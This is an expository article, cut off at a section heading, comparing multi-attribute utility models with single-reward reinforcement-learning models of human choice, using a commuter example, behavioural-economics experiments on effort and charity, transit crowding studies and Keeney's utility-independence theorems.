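# Multi-attribute utility models and single-reward models of human behaviour

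## Two ways to model why a person chose

Multi-attribute utility models and single-reward models are two families of formal models of human choice. A multi-attribute model scores each option on several attributes, such as effort, comfort and social approval, and combines the scores by a rule. A single-reward model assigns one number to each outcome, or to each step of a person's behaviour, and explains the behaviour as the pursuit of high numbers, without representing anything that underlies those numbers. Economists, psychologists and transport planners have worked with multi-attribute models since the 1960s. A single reward is the standard way to express a goal in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which an artificial agent learns by trial and error which actions increase a numerical signal. People use both kinds of model to forecast behaviour and to build software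 that imitates people or acts for them.

### A commuter's choice

Suppose a commuter can get to work by bicycle, bus or car, and cares about the trip's ease, its comfort, and what her colleagues think of how she travels. Ease, comfort and her colleagues' opinion are attributes, which are differences between the options that matter to the person and are measured on a stated scale. Here every scale runs from 0 to 1 and higher is better, so the bicycle's score of 0.1 for ease means a hard ride. Her colleagues approve of cycling and think poorly of driving.

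| Option | Ease | Comfort | Approval | Total | Predicted chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.52 | 22% |
| Bus | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 37% |
| Car | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | 41% |

The totals use weights of 0.3 for ease, 0.3 for comfort and 0.4 for approval. A weight sets how much a change in one attribute affects the total. The total for the bus is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.57. The weights also imply a trade-off rate between any two attributes. This commuter would give up 0.75 units of approval for one more unit of ease, because 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

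A preference is a ranking of two options, in which the commuter either likes one better or is indifferent. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The totals in the table are the values of one such function. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates a classical result of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences among gambles meet four consistency conditions, there is a utility function whose average value ranks the gambles as the person does, and only its unit and zero point are arbitrary. Multiplying every total by 100 and adding 7 would therefore represent the same preferences, so a total of 0.57 means nothing on its own.

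Read strictly, the table has her driving every day of her life on the strength of a margin of 0.01. Real commuters vary, so modellers usually turn utilities into probabilities. The most common way is the logit choice rule, under which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility times a consistency parameter:

P(option) = exp(consistency × utility of the option) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all options

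With a consistency parameter of 10, the exponentials are about 181 for the bicycle, 299 for the bus and 330 for the car, and dividing each by their sum gives the percentages in the last column. Bierlaire's *Derivation of the logit model* shows that every option becomes equally likely as the parameter approaches zero, and that the best option is always chosen in the limit as the parameter grows. Bierlaire also warns that fitting the model to choices can identify only the product of the parameter and the weights. For example, weights of 3, 3 and 4 with a parameter of 1 would give exactly the percentages in the table.

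The modeller partly decides what the randomness represents. Kenneth Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2009) splits utility into a part the researcher knows, except for some parameters, and a part the researcher treats as random. So the bus's 37 per cent could mean that this commuter takes the bus on 37 mornings in 100, depending on things the three attributes leave out, such as rain or a late start. It could also mean that 37 in 100 commuters with the same scores take the bus.

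### What "single reward" can mean

A multi-attribute model that ranks options by a total gives each option a single number, such as the bus's 0.57, just as a single-reward model does. In reinforcement learning, turning several scores or rewards into one is called scalarisation. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026), for instance, the environment gives a list of rewards, one for each objective, and applying a person's weights turns the list into a single reward.

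Researchers who disagree about whether reward is enough to produce intelligence still agree that a single reward can combine several objectives. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that maximising reward is enough, and remarked that one reward signal "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew, Smith and colleagues disputed their argument in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), but accepted that an agent with a single reward must be maximising either one of its competing objectives or some scalarised combination of them. The phrase "single reward" covers both of these very different agents, and it can refer to at least three different claims.

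One way to model a choice is to assume that only one attribute matters. A commuter might care only about ease, in which case she would choose the car (0.9) over the bus (0.7) and the bicycle (0.1), and no amount of admiration from colleagues would make her cycle. This is a strong claim about a person's psychology, and seeing her give up some ease for another attribute even once would refute it.

A much weaker claim is that the model needs only one number per option. The modeller keeps the last two columns of the table and discards the attributes. This claim implies nothing about what the commuter cares about, and the model fits her past choices exactly as well as before, because the logit rule uses only the totals. The reward models behind many chatbots are somewhat similar. Developers collect people's comparisons between pairs of answers and train a model to give each answer a score that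 agrees with them. *LEMUR* (2026) describes the standard method as distilling the comparisons into one scalar reward, which can conflate distinct criteria. Unlike the commuter's totals, a trained reward model computes its score from the text, so it can score an answer that nobody has rated. But it lacks an explicit breakdown of how much each criterion, such as accuracy or politeness, contributed to the score.

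In reinforcement learning, the single-reward claim is usually about behaviour over time. A reward function gives an agent a number at each step, and the agent looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, that maximises the sum of those numbers. A discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the present situation and action, not on what happened before.

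Suppose cycling makes the commuter fitter, so that the bicycle's ease rises by 0.1 with each ride, from 0.1 on the first morning to 1.0 on the tenth. Her reward each morning is the weighted total, which is 0.58 every day for driving, and for cycling is 0.52 on the first day and rises by 0.03 each day after that. Over ten mornings with a discount factor of 0.9, always cycling is worth 4.10 and always driving 3.78. With a discount factor of 0.5, driving is worth more, at 1.16 compared with 1.10 for cycling. Two people with identical weights would then follow different policies because one of them gives more weight to future rewards. The reward is Markov only if the description of each morning includes how fit she is. Otherwise, the reward for cycling depends on her past rides.

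The reward in this example is summed over time and also combines three attributes. So a proof that someone's behaviour can be represented as maximising a summed reward is no evidence that the person cares about only one thing. The disagreement is about whether a model should represent the attributes or keep only the reward number.

### What the attributes add

If the totals alone fit the commuter's past choices just as well, the reason to model the attributes must be that they help predict choices she has not yet made. Suppose she moves to a shift on which nobody sees her arrive. Approval no longer counts, and the totals become 0.12 for the bicycle, 0.33 for the bus and 0.54 for the car. With the same consistency parameter, the logit rule now gives probabilities of about 1, 11 and 88 per cent. A modeller who had stored only the original totals of 0.52, 0.57 and 0.58 would still predict 22,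 37 and 41 per cent, and would have to observe her for some weeks to correct the prediction.

Or suppose a shop starts selling an electric bicycle that scores 0.7 for ease, 0.35 for comfort and 0.9 for approval. Its total is 0.675, higher than any of the old options, and the multi-attribute model predicts that she will choose it on about 51 per cent of mornings, even though she has never ridden one. A model that stores only the totals for the old options has no value for the bicycle, so it can't make this prediction.

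These predictions depend on the modeller's assumptions. If part of what the modeller called approval was the commuter's own pride in cycling, that part will remain when the audience is gone. The weights might also change when the job does. And the logit rule has the electric bicycle take its share from the three old options in proportion to what each had, which is hard to believe when it is so similar to a bicycle. This last problem comes from the choice rule, which a modeller could replace while keeping the attributes.

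Vamplew and colleagues make the corresponding argument about artificial agents. An agent that receives its rewards separately can learn about each while acting on its current goal, so it can adapt almost at once when the goal changes, whereas an agent that has only received the total has no basis for adapting.

In a well-known test on real commuters in the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden forecast the use of BART, the San Francisco area's new electric railway, before it began running. The official forecast, based loosely on a model of aggregate flows between city zones, was that BART would carry about 15 per cent of work trips. McFadden's team instead surveyed individual travellers, modelled each person's choice from the attributes of the available modes of transport, and predicted 6.3 per cent. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent.

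The result is impressive for a means of transport that did not exist when the survey began, but McFadden conceded in Access Magazine in 2002 that the team had been partly "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated both how far people would walk to public transport and how many would stay on the buses, and these mistakes probably pushed its forecast of the railway's share in opposite directions. The official forecast was not a single-reward model either, so the episode does not test one family of models against the other. It does show that a model can use attributes to forecast how many people will choose a new option, which is impossible with only one number for each existing option.

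Models used in practice usually fall between the two. *Human Behavioral Models Using Utility Theory and Prospect Theory* (Annaswamy and Nair, 2022) describes a survey of 955 people in greater Boston about public transport, shared rides and exclusive hailed cars. The utility of a trip was a weighted sum of the fare and the minutes spent walking, waiting and riding, plus a constant for everything else about that kind of transport. Dividing a time weight by the fare weight gives the price people would pay to avoid that time, about $68 for an hour of walking and about $12 for an hour of riding on public transport.

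Relative to public transport, the constant was −2.59 for the hailed car and −2.22 for the shared ride. At the estimated fare weight, these are equivalent to adding roughly $50 and $43 to the fare. So a large part of the difference between the options was, in effect, one unexplained number per option. If a city introduced a fourth kind of transport, it could reuse the time and fare weights but would have to guess the new option's constant.

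### Where the two models came from

Psychologists and decision analysts developed multi-attribute utility theory in the 1960s and early 1970s. Winterfeldt and Fischer (1973), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*, trace it to work by Yntema and Torgerson in 1961 and by Shepard in 1964. They illustrate it with a choice between cars that differ in cost, comfort, prestige and performance. *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*, a 1969 memorandum by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa for the RAND Corporation, describes each alternative as a sequence of scores, with examples from medical treatment and from transport in the north-eastern United States. Keeney's *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, based on a 1969 doctoral thesis that Raiffa supervised, sets out assumptions that make multi-attribute utility functions easier to assess.

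Much of this work was meant to help people decide and only secondarily to predict their choices. The reasoning was that people tend to be inconsistent when they judge complicated options as a whole, so an analyst should have them judge one attribute at a time and then add up the judgments for them. The forecasting branch, which includes McFadden's railway study, drew on separate work on choice by Thurstone, Marschak and Luce.

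Multi-attribute utility models were weakest at handling time. Winterfeldt and Fischer thought that the most common real decisions probably involve several attributes, uncertain results and outcomes that arrive at different dates, and they reported that no available model covered all three. By contrast, basic reinforcement learning handles uncertainty and delay, but its reward already combines everything the agent is supposed to care about. For example, a robot learning to leave a maze might get a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside.

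The general claim behind this practice is the reward hypothesis, which Bowling and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximising, on average, the "cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it was meant to organise thinking about goals, much as the expected utility hypothesis had done earlier. Bowling and colleagues work out the exact conditions on preferences under which the reward hypothesis is true, without affirming or refuting it.

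The newest overview, Abel and Ho's *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), brings reward close to the older idea of utility. It argues that a reward of "7" means nothing by itself. In this account, a reward function is notation for a set of preferences among policies, so two functions with quite different numbers can express the same goal.

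## Choosing the attributes and showing that people trade them

So far we have assumed that the commuter cares about ease, comfort and approval. Anyone who models a real person has to choose which attributes to include, and a bad choice leads to bad forecasts however carefully the modeller estimates the weights.

### What makes a good list

In *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, Keeney (1975) recalls his doctoral study of the preferences of the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. Her two attributes were the percentage of blood requested by doctors that the hospital did not have, and the percentage of blood that was not used within its legal lifetime of 21 days.

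Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives the usual tests for such a list. It should be complete, measurable in practice, free of double counting and as short as possible. It should also be decomposable, so that an analyst can assess it in parts, but whether it can be depends on how the attributes combine. The nurse's list does well on these tests, but the commuter's needs revision.

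To check whether the list of attributes is complete, a modeller can imagine two options with identical scores and ask whether the commuter would be indifferent between them. Two buses could be equally easy, comfortable and respectable even though one gets her to work 40 minutes late. She would prefer the other bus, so the list is missing arrival time. Leaving it out would also distort the weights on the other attributes. If the bus that arrives on time is usually the crowded one, a modeller who ignores arrival time will see her choose it every morning and wrongly infer that she likes crowds.

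Approval is the hardest of the three to measure. A modeller could score ease by the commuter's heart rate or the minutes she spends pedalling, but a modeller who gives the bus 0.6 for approval has to explain what would make it 0.7. The modeller could tie the scale to something an observer can check, such as how many colleagues see the commuter arrive.

Exertion is easy to count twice here, because a hard ride is also uncomfortable. Suppose the modeller set the bicycle's comfort score as low as 0.3 only because of the exertion, which the ease score of 0.1 already covers. Without the exertion, the comfort score would be 0.6. The bicycle's total would then rise from 0.52 to 0.61, above the car's 0.58, and its predicted share would rise from 22 to 41 per cent, although nothing about the commuter has changed.

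A modeller can shorten the list of attributes by dropping any that do not differ between the options. Fujishima and Matsumoto (2026), in *Estimating Rail Commuter Preferences under Endogenous Crowding*, could leave the fare out of a model of train choice on a Tokyo line because it depended on the stations and not on the train. A modeller can also hold attributes constant. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem asked twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landings that differed only in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel, with everything else at a standard level. Each pilot then chose the better of two landings forty times, and Yntema and Klem judged the match between these choices and the fitted utility functions satisfactory.

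A list of attributes can seem sensible by all these criteria and still not describe how anyone chooses. The decisive test is to change one attribute, hold the others fixed and see whether people's choices change. To show that people also trade the attribute, an experimenter has to find something that compensates them for a worse score on it. Money is convenient because the experimenter can vary it in known steps.

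### Effort: ten minutes of pressing keys

DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, ran this kind of test on effort. They recruited 9,861 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person received a flat fee of $1 to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, and scored a point for every pair. The economists randomly assigned people to 18 treatments, which differed in little more than one paragraph of the instructions.

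| Treatment | Average points | Rise over no piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| No piece rate | 1,521 | – |
| Unconditional gift of 40 cents | 1,602 | 5% |
| "Please try as hard as you can" | 1,740 | 14% |
| Promise to show how the score ranks | 1,761 | 16% |
| News that many people scored over 2,000 | 1,848 | 21% |
| 1 cent per 1,000 points | 1,883 | 24% |
| 1% chance of $1 per 100 points | 1,896 | 25% |
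| 1 cent per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,907 | 25% |
| 10 cents per 100 points to the Red Cross | 1,918 | 26% |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid in four weeks | 1,970 | 30% |
| 50% chance of 2 cents per 100 points | 1,977 | 30% |
| 1 cent per 100 points, paid in two weeks | 2,004 | 32% |
| 1 cent per 100 points | 2,029 | 33% |
| 4 cents per 100 points | 2,132 | 40% |
| 40 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,136 | 40% |
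| 40 cents, lost if below 2,000 points | 2,155 | 42% |
| 10 cents per 100 points | 2,175 | 43% |
| 80 cents for reaching 2,000 points | 2,188 | 44% |

With about 550 people in each treatment, differences of more than 85 points are statistically significant.

To get from these averages to a cost of effort, DellaVigna and Pope assume that a person who scores e points earns a piece rate p on each, gets some non-monetary reward s from each, and bears a total cost c(e). The person chooses e to maximise

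(s + p)e − c(e)

The cost of one more point, c′(e), rises with the number already scored. So it pays to go on until the next point costs exactly what it brings in, which is where c′(e) = s + p. The main version of the model uses the cost function c(e) = k·e^(1+γ)/(1+γ), in which γ says how steeply the cost of a further point climbs and k only sets the scale. Then c′(e) = k·e^γ, and the best level of effort is

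e = ((s + p)/k)^(1/γ)

Three averages are enough to find the three unknowns. Since s is tiny, moving from 1 cent to 10 cents multiplies s + p by almost ten. Output rose only by a factor of 2,175/2,029, or 1.072, so γ is ln 10 / ln 1.072, which is about 33. This means a 1 per cent increase in the reward per point raises output by about 0.03 per cent. Using the unpaid group's 1,521 points, we then get an s of about 0.0000007 cents per point.

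A model with three free numbers will always fit three averages, so the fit is no evidence for it. The evidence comes from two treatments left out of the calculation. For 4 cents per 100 points, the model predicts 2,116 points, and people scored 2,132. For 1 cent per 1,000 points, it predicts 1,893, and they scored 1,883. The 208 academic experts whom DellaVigna and Pope asked for forecasts expected only 1,657 points on average in the second treatment, though they knew the results for 0, 1 and 10 cents. Some earlier experiments had suggested that very low pay offends workers and makes them do less than they would for nothing.

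People will therefore work harder for money, by amounts that a simple formula can forecast. The model also needs the term s, which is hard to interpret. Without it, the model predicts that unpaid workers would not press any keys. DellaVigna and Pope say that s could stand for a sense of duty, gratitude for the $1, enjoyment of the task as a game, competitiveness, or a wish to have the work approved. That makes it a remainder, much like the constant for the hailed car in the Boston transport survey. The data also barely constrain its value. The standard error of s is larger than the estimate in all four versions of the model, and a different cost function makes s almost five times as large.

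The three psychological treatments, with no money at stake, presumably worked by raising s. Putting 1,848 points into the formula implies that the news about other people's high scores motivated workers as much as 0.045 cents per 100 points would have, or less than a cent for the whole ten minutes. The 21 per cent increase in output need not reflect a powerful motive, because a very small reward can produce it when people start from almost no motivation.

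The same steep cost curve can also make a motive hard to detect. Doubling s would raise output by about 2 per cent, or some 30 points, which is roughly the standard error of the unpaid group's average. So an attribute may still matter even if changing it has no detectable effect on behaviour, because the person may have little room to respond.

### Regard for a charity or an employer

The two Red Cross treatments separate two attributes that a modeller could easily confuse. One is what economists call pure altruism, which means caring about how much money the charity receives. The other is warm glow, which means liking to help regardless of how much the help brings in. If pure altruism motivated the workers, they should have worked harder when the charity got ten times as much per point, but they scored almost the same in both treatments (1,907 and 1,918 points).

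DellaVigna and Pope weight each motive relative to money for oneself, which has a weight of 1. In the main version of the model, the weight on altruism is 0.003 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.024 to 0.042), and the weight on warm glow, scaled to the 1-cent rate, is 0.125 (interval 0.003 to 0.6). Together these estimates imply that a cent for the Red Cross motivated people about as much as an eighth of a cent for themselves, and that ten cents for the Red Cross motivated them hardly any more than one cent did. A modeller who listed "money raised for charity" as an attribute would have identified a real motive but measured it on the wrong scale. The median expert made that mistake, with forecasts that implied a weight of 0.068 on altruism.

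*Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange with a Piece-Rate Design* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2020) examines whether people treat an employer in the same way. The researchers hired 446 people to spend six hours preparing envelopes, mostly for charities, in 20-minute batches. Pay varied between batches. One charity paid a flat $7, another paid 20 cents per envelope, and a third paid a mixture of the two. The workers knew how much their work was worth to the employer, which also varied. Some batches were only for practice, and for others a donor had promised to match whatever the envelopes raised.

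Moving from flat pay to 20 cents per envelope raised output by 12 per cent. Workers prepared 10 per cent more envelopes when the charity would use them than when they were practising, so they cared whether the work served a purpose. But doubling the work's value to the charity through the donor's match added only 1.6 per cent, which could be chance. The Red Cross results showed the same pattern with different people and a more artificial task.

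The experiment also tested gifts. For the last two batches, some workers got $14 instead of $7, others got $7 and a gift-wrapped thermos, and others got only $3. None of these changes had a significant effect on output, but a second experiment suggests that workers do return an employer's generosity. DellaVigna and colleagues paid 300 people $60 for two hours of data entry, then asked whether they would stay for up to an hour longer. On average, they stayed 2.2 minutes without extra pay, 12.3 minutes at 25 cents a minute, and 29.9 minutes at 50 cents a minute. An unexpected $15 beforehand added 5.6 minutes of unpaid work, and a thermos added 4.2 minutes.

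Gifts raised output by less than 1 per cent in the first experiment and working time by more than 200 per cent in the second. Most of that gap arises because people can't stuff envelopes much faster than they already do, but can easily stay another five minutes. Once DellaVigna and colleagues allow for this, the estimated increase in regard for the employer after a gift of money is 0.15 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (For the thermos a difference remains, though a much smaller one.) A list of attributes may therefore need to divide "effort" into how hard a person works and for how long, since the first is much harder to increase.

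### Approval: adding an audience

Warm glow differs from approval, but the commuter's own pride in cycling and her colleagues' admiration lead to the same choices as long as the colleagues are watching. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing only the audience.

Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride*, did this in experiments on exercise and on work for charity. They made some people's performance public and measured what people would pay to have their results shown or kept private at different levels of performance. In every experiment, recognition increased the desirable behaviour. An earlier version of the paper, *The Deadweight Loss of Social Recognition* (2019), estimated that it raised attendance at a group of YMCA gyms in North Carolina by 17 to 23 per cent over a month.

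The money values are more informative for a modeller than the increase in attendance. High performers gained considerably from publicity, and low performers lost considerably. In the YMCA experiment, doing badly in public also hurt people more than doing well by the same margin pleased them. In the charity experiment, people in a classroom, a laboratory and an online sample pressed keys. Fries (2023), in *Replication Report*, reran the analysis of that experiment and reproduced the original results.

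Approval therefore has a neutral point, with pride above it and shame below. The commuter's scale from 0 to 1 does not show this. Suppose her neutral point is 0.5. Being seen on the bicycle, which scores 1.0, then adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to her total, and being seen in the car, which scores 0.1, subtracts 0.16. Moving the neutral point changes every total by the same amount, so it does not affect her choice among the three ways of travelling, but it matters if she can choose whether to be seen. When she has to drive, she might pay to park out of sight.

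### Comfort: the price of a crowded train

Comfort is harder to vary by measured amounts, and most of the evidence on it comes from public transport, where crowding differs from one train to the next. Researchers often report a crowding multiplier, which *A Dynamic Choice Model with Heterogeneous Decision Rules* (2020) defines as the value of travel time in crowded conditions divided by its value in uncrowded ones. With a multiplier of 1.5, ten crowded minutes are as unpleasant as fifteen uncrowded ones. The older estimates come mainly from surveys about hypothetical trips, and people do not always travel as they say they would. Several newer estimates use data from real journeys.

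On real journeys, as with the commuter's late bus, it can be hard to separate one attribute from another. Trains are full because they arrive when everyone needs to be at work. Gu, Tang and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Crowding*, a study of the Beijing subway, where from December 2015 passengers paid 30 per cent less if they entered one of 16 suburban stations before 7 a.m. The discount gave people a reason to travel early that had nothing to do with crowding or working hours. The researchers inferred each passenger's ideal arrival time from "coworkers", people who used to reach the same station at about the same time but lived elsewhere and could not get the discount. To isolate crowding that did not reflect the passenger's own rush hour, they counted infrequent travellers who shared part of the ride but were going between other, distant stations.

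Passengers were willing to pay about 0.05 yuan a minute to have one fewer person per square metre. That is about 2 yuan on a typical 40-minute ride, when the average fare was about 5 yuan. They would also pay about 2 yuan to avoid arriving 15 minutes away from their ideal time. So these passengers traded comfort for both money and punctuality, and those with higher incomes would pay more for comfort.

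Rail passengers in Tokyo seem to mind crowding much less. Fujishima and Matsumoto used a 2015 government survey in which passengers reported where and when they got on and off and what time they started work, and inferred each commuter's train from the timetable. Each minute of arriving too early was as bad as 0.39 minutes of extra travel, and each minute of arriving too late was as bad as 0.49. Crowding on a train at 100 per cent of its capacity added the equivalent of only 0.04 minutes to each minute of travel. Over a 40-minute journey, that is equivalent to 1.6 minutes of extra travel, so avoiding the crowding would not be worth arriving even five minutes too early. The crowding estimate depends on how the model sets the desired arrival time, and in some versions it falls to zero.

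The other recent estimates are higher. *Crowding valuation in urban tram and bus transportation* used Dutch travellers' actual routes and found that time counts 1.16 times as much when all seats are taken, and 1.31 times as much for frequent travellers. On the London metro, according to *Public transport crowding valuation in a post-pandemic era*, the multiplier rises by 0.42 with each further step of crowding once the seats are full. Some of the variation arises because the studies measure crowding on different scales. A train at capacity in Tokyo, a tram with every seat taken and an extra passenger per square metre in Beijing do not cause the same discomfort. *A systematic review on crowding valuation in public transport*, which covers 40 studies, found that the values also differ by mode of transport, place and kind of data.

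Comfort therefore belongs on the list of attributes, but a weight estimated in one city does not apply well in another, so a modeller in Rotterdam should not use the figure from Tokyo. Any figure from a model that guesses when people want to arrive also calls for caution.

### Effort that people want, and choices that matter in themselves

All of this treats effort as a cost, but Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola argued in *The Effort Paradox* (2018) that people also value it. People may value something more because they worked for it, and some seek out pursuits, such as mountaineering, that would lose their appeal if easy. The key-pressing experiment can't show how common this is, because s includes any pleasure in the exertion and so reflects only the balance of pleasure and cost.

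If the commuter likes a hard ride, her ease scale runs the wrong way for at least part of its length. One remedy is to keep the attribute and let its value peak at a moderate level of exertion. The peak might move during the day, since she may want a hard ride in the morning but not after eight hours at work. Another remedy is to add an attribute for accomplishment, which she gets only if she travels to work under her own power. The two remedies make different predictions about whether a gym in the office basement could replace the bicycle, which it could only if she just wants exercise. Both suggest that the new electric bicycle will do worse than the 51 per cent that the original weights predicted, because the motor removes what she liked.

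In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen described a guest at a garden party who can see which chair is the most comfortable. He would be delighted if the host led him to it, but if he has to choose for himself, he takes another. No utility function defined over chairs alone can represent this, because the most comfortable chair would have to rank both above and below the other one.

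The remedy is to include who did the choosing in the description of the outcome. Suppose the best chair is worth 1.0 in comfort and the other 0.7, and that taking the best one himself lowers its value to the guest by 0.4. If he chooses, the best chair is worth 0.6, so he takes the other. If the host assigns him the best chair, it keeps its full value and he prefers it. The act of choosing is now an attribute. It may really be approval, which could again be tested by removing the audience: if the guest sits in the best chair when the garden is empty, he was worried about what people would think. The same might be true of the commuter's car, since colleagues who think poorly of someone for choosing to drive may not mind if the firm has assigned her a company car.

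### Whether enough attributes could explain anything

One objection to remedies of this kind is that if a modeller may add an attribute whenever a choice looks odd, no choice can count against the model. In the extreme case, every option in every situation would have its own attribute, such as "being the bus on a wet Tuesday". The model would then fit any behaviour, but it would predict new choices no better than a bare list of totals.

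The objection is right about attributes that explain only the choice they were added to explain. An attribute is worth including if it also predicts other choices. DellaVigna (2018), in *Structural Behavioral Economics*, calls prediction outside the sample a stronger test than fit within it, and mentions a case in which two models fitted the data about equally well and could be distinguished only by their predictions for new data. He also sees an advantage in many researchers using the same few simple models, because they can then check whether the estimates hold across settings.

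Warm glow is a good test case because it could easily have been added just to fit the results. DellaVigna and Pope registered their design and basic model before seeing the results, but the warm-glow version was not part of that plan. If the key-pressing task were the only evidence for it, a sceptic could reasonably dismiss it. But people were also indifferent to how much their work was worth in the envelope experiment and in earlier studies. In five earlier papers that compared a low with a high payment to charity, the average difference in effort was 0.003 standard deviations.

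An attribute's size must also be believable. When one American company began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan unless they opted out, participation rose from about 45 to about 90 per cent. The effort of filling in the enrolment form, which takes perhaps a couple of hours, would explain the direction of this change. But DellaVigna calculated that for a 30-year-old on an average salary, with an ordinary discount rate and an employer who adds 50 cents to every dollar saved, filling in the form would have to be as unpleasant as losing almost $14,000. The key-pressers showed that effort is a reasonable attribute to include, but it can't explain this choice without something else, such as a tendency to put off unpleasant tasks.

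The same standard applies to Sen's guest. If he avoids the best chair because taking the best thing for himself bothers him, he should also leave the largest slice of cake, but accept it happily when someone else puts it on his plate. If he heads straight for the best chair at the next party, with everyone watching, the modeller should drop the attribute, or at least lower its weight, rather than treat that party as a special case.

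## Choosing how the attributes combine

Each total in the commuter's table is a weighted sum, so a given improvement in comfort adds the same amount on a hard ride as on an easy one. But she might care little about approval when she arrives exhausted, or she might refuse any trip below some level of comfort, whatever else it offered. Decision theorists have worked out which patterns of preference justify a sum and which require another rule.

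### Three questions about independence

A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if a person's preferences between options that differ only in that group do not depend on the levels of the rest. A modeller could test this for ease and comfort by asking the commuter, "If your colleagues approved of both trips, would you rather have an easy trip standing up or a harder one in a good seat? And if they disapproved of both?" If her answer changes, the trade-off between ease and comfort depends on approval. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, gives the example of a sandwich in which how thick someone wants the peanut butter depends on how thick the jelly is.

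Utility independence is the same idea applied to gambles. Comfort is utility independent of ease and approval if the commuter's preferences among gambles on comfort alone stay the same whatever levels the other two are fixed at. The modeller could ask: "Your bus is equally likely to be very comfortable or very uncomfortable. What certain level of comfort would be just as good? Would you say the same if your colleagues looked down on the bus?" Jitesh Panchal's lecture slides *Multi-attribute Utility Theory*, which follow Keeney and Raiffa's textbook, apply this test to a fire department. The analyst asks what arrival time for the first ladder truck is as good as an even chance of one minute or five if the second truck arrives after six minutes, then repeats the question with the second truck arriving after eight.

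Additive independence is stricter, because it requires that preferences among gambles depend only on the chances of each attribute's levels, and not on which levels occur together. The definition goes back to *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (Fishburn, 1965), which states it as indifference between special pairs of gambles. For example, the commuter could be offered a choice between two coin tosses. The first gives her a trip that is either easy and admired or hard and despised. The second gives her one that is either easy but despised or hard but admired. Both give her a 50 per cent chance of ease and a 50 per cent chance of admiration. If she prefers one toss to the other, her utility is not a sum of separate utilities for ease and admiration.

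### Adding or multiplying

A theorem that Keeney (1974) proved in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* connects the first two conditions to a formula. Suppose the commuter's preferences for ease and comfort together are preferentially independent of approval, those for ease and approval together are preferentially independent of comfort, and ease is utility independent of both other attributes. Then her utility function takes one of two forms. The additive form is

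u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + k₃u₃

and the multiplicative form is

1 + ku = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂)(1 + kk₃u₃)

Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the separate utilities of ease, comfort and approval, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The scaling constant k₁ is the utility of a trip with the best ease and the worst comfort and approval, and k₂ and k₃ are defined in the same way for comfort and approval.

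If the three constants sum to 1, the additive form holds and they are ordinary weights. Otherwise the multiplicative form holds, and k is the non-zero number above −1 for which a trip with the best level of every attribute has a utility of 1. Keeney shows that k is positive when the constants sum to less than 1, and between −1 and 0 when they sum to more. The attributes are complements if k is positive, meaning each is worth more when the others are good, and substitutes if k is negative. With only two attributes, the theorem requires each to be utility independent of the other.

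The theorem greatly reduces the number of constants the modeller needs. If the modeller assumed only that each attribute was utility independent of the rest, every combination of attributes could need its own constant, up to 7 for three attributes and 1,023 for ten. The additive and multiplicative forms need only one per attribute. The theorem's conditions are also fairly easy to check, because each concerns either a trade-off between two attributes or a gamble on one. Keeney says the two forms may be good approximations even where the conditions do not hold exactly.

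Take just ease (x) and approval (y), with a scaling constant of 0.4 for each and utilities that rise in a straight line. A trip with the best level of both must score 1, so an interaction term has to supply the missing 0.2:

u = 0.4x + 0.4y + 0.2xy

A balanced trip with 0.5 on both attributes scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.45. A lopsided one with 1 for ease and 0 for approval scores 0.40. An additive rule with weights of 0.5 would give both trips 0.5. The trade-off rate is also no longer constant, since a unit of approval adds 0.4 to the score on the hardest ride and 0.6 on the easiest.

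The coin tosses show the same difference. An even chance of (1, 1) or (0, 0) is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and an even chance of (1, 0) or (0, 1) is worth 0.4, so this commuter would choose the first toss. Under an additive model, both tosses are worth 0.5. Someone who chose the second toss would be treating ease and approval as substitutes.

In Panchal's worked example, an official's answers lead to a utility function in which the fire department's ladder trucks are substitutes, so the second truck's arrival matters more the later the first one is. On a scale from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best, the constants are 0.81 for the first truck and 0.34 for the second. They sum to 1.15, and an interaction term of −0.15 brings the utility of the best response back to 1.

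The choice of form can change a forecast. Suppose the commuter's constants were 0.15, 0.15 and 0.2, half her original weights. Then k is about 4.8, and the utilities are 0.32 for the bicycle, 0.43 for the bus and 0.41 for the car. The bus moves into first place because it has no very low score. With the same consistency parameter of 10, the logit rule now predicts that she takes the bus on 45 per cent of mornings instead of 37, and the bicycle on 16 per cent instead of 22.

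### Ranking trips, ranking gambles and measuring strength

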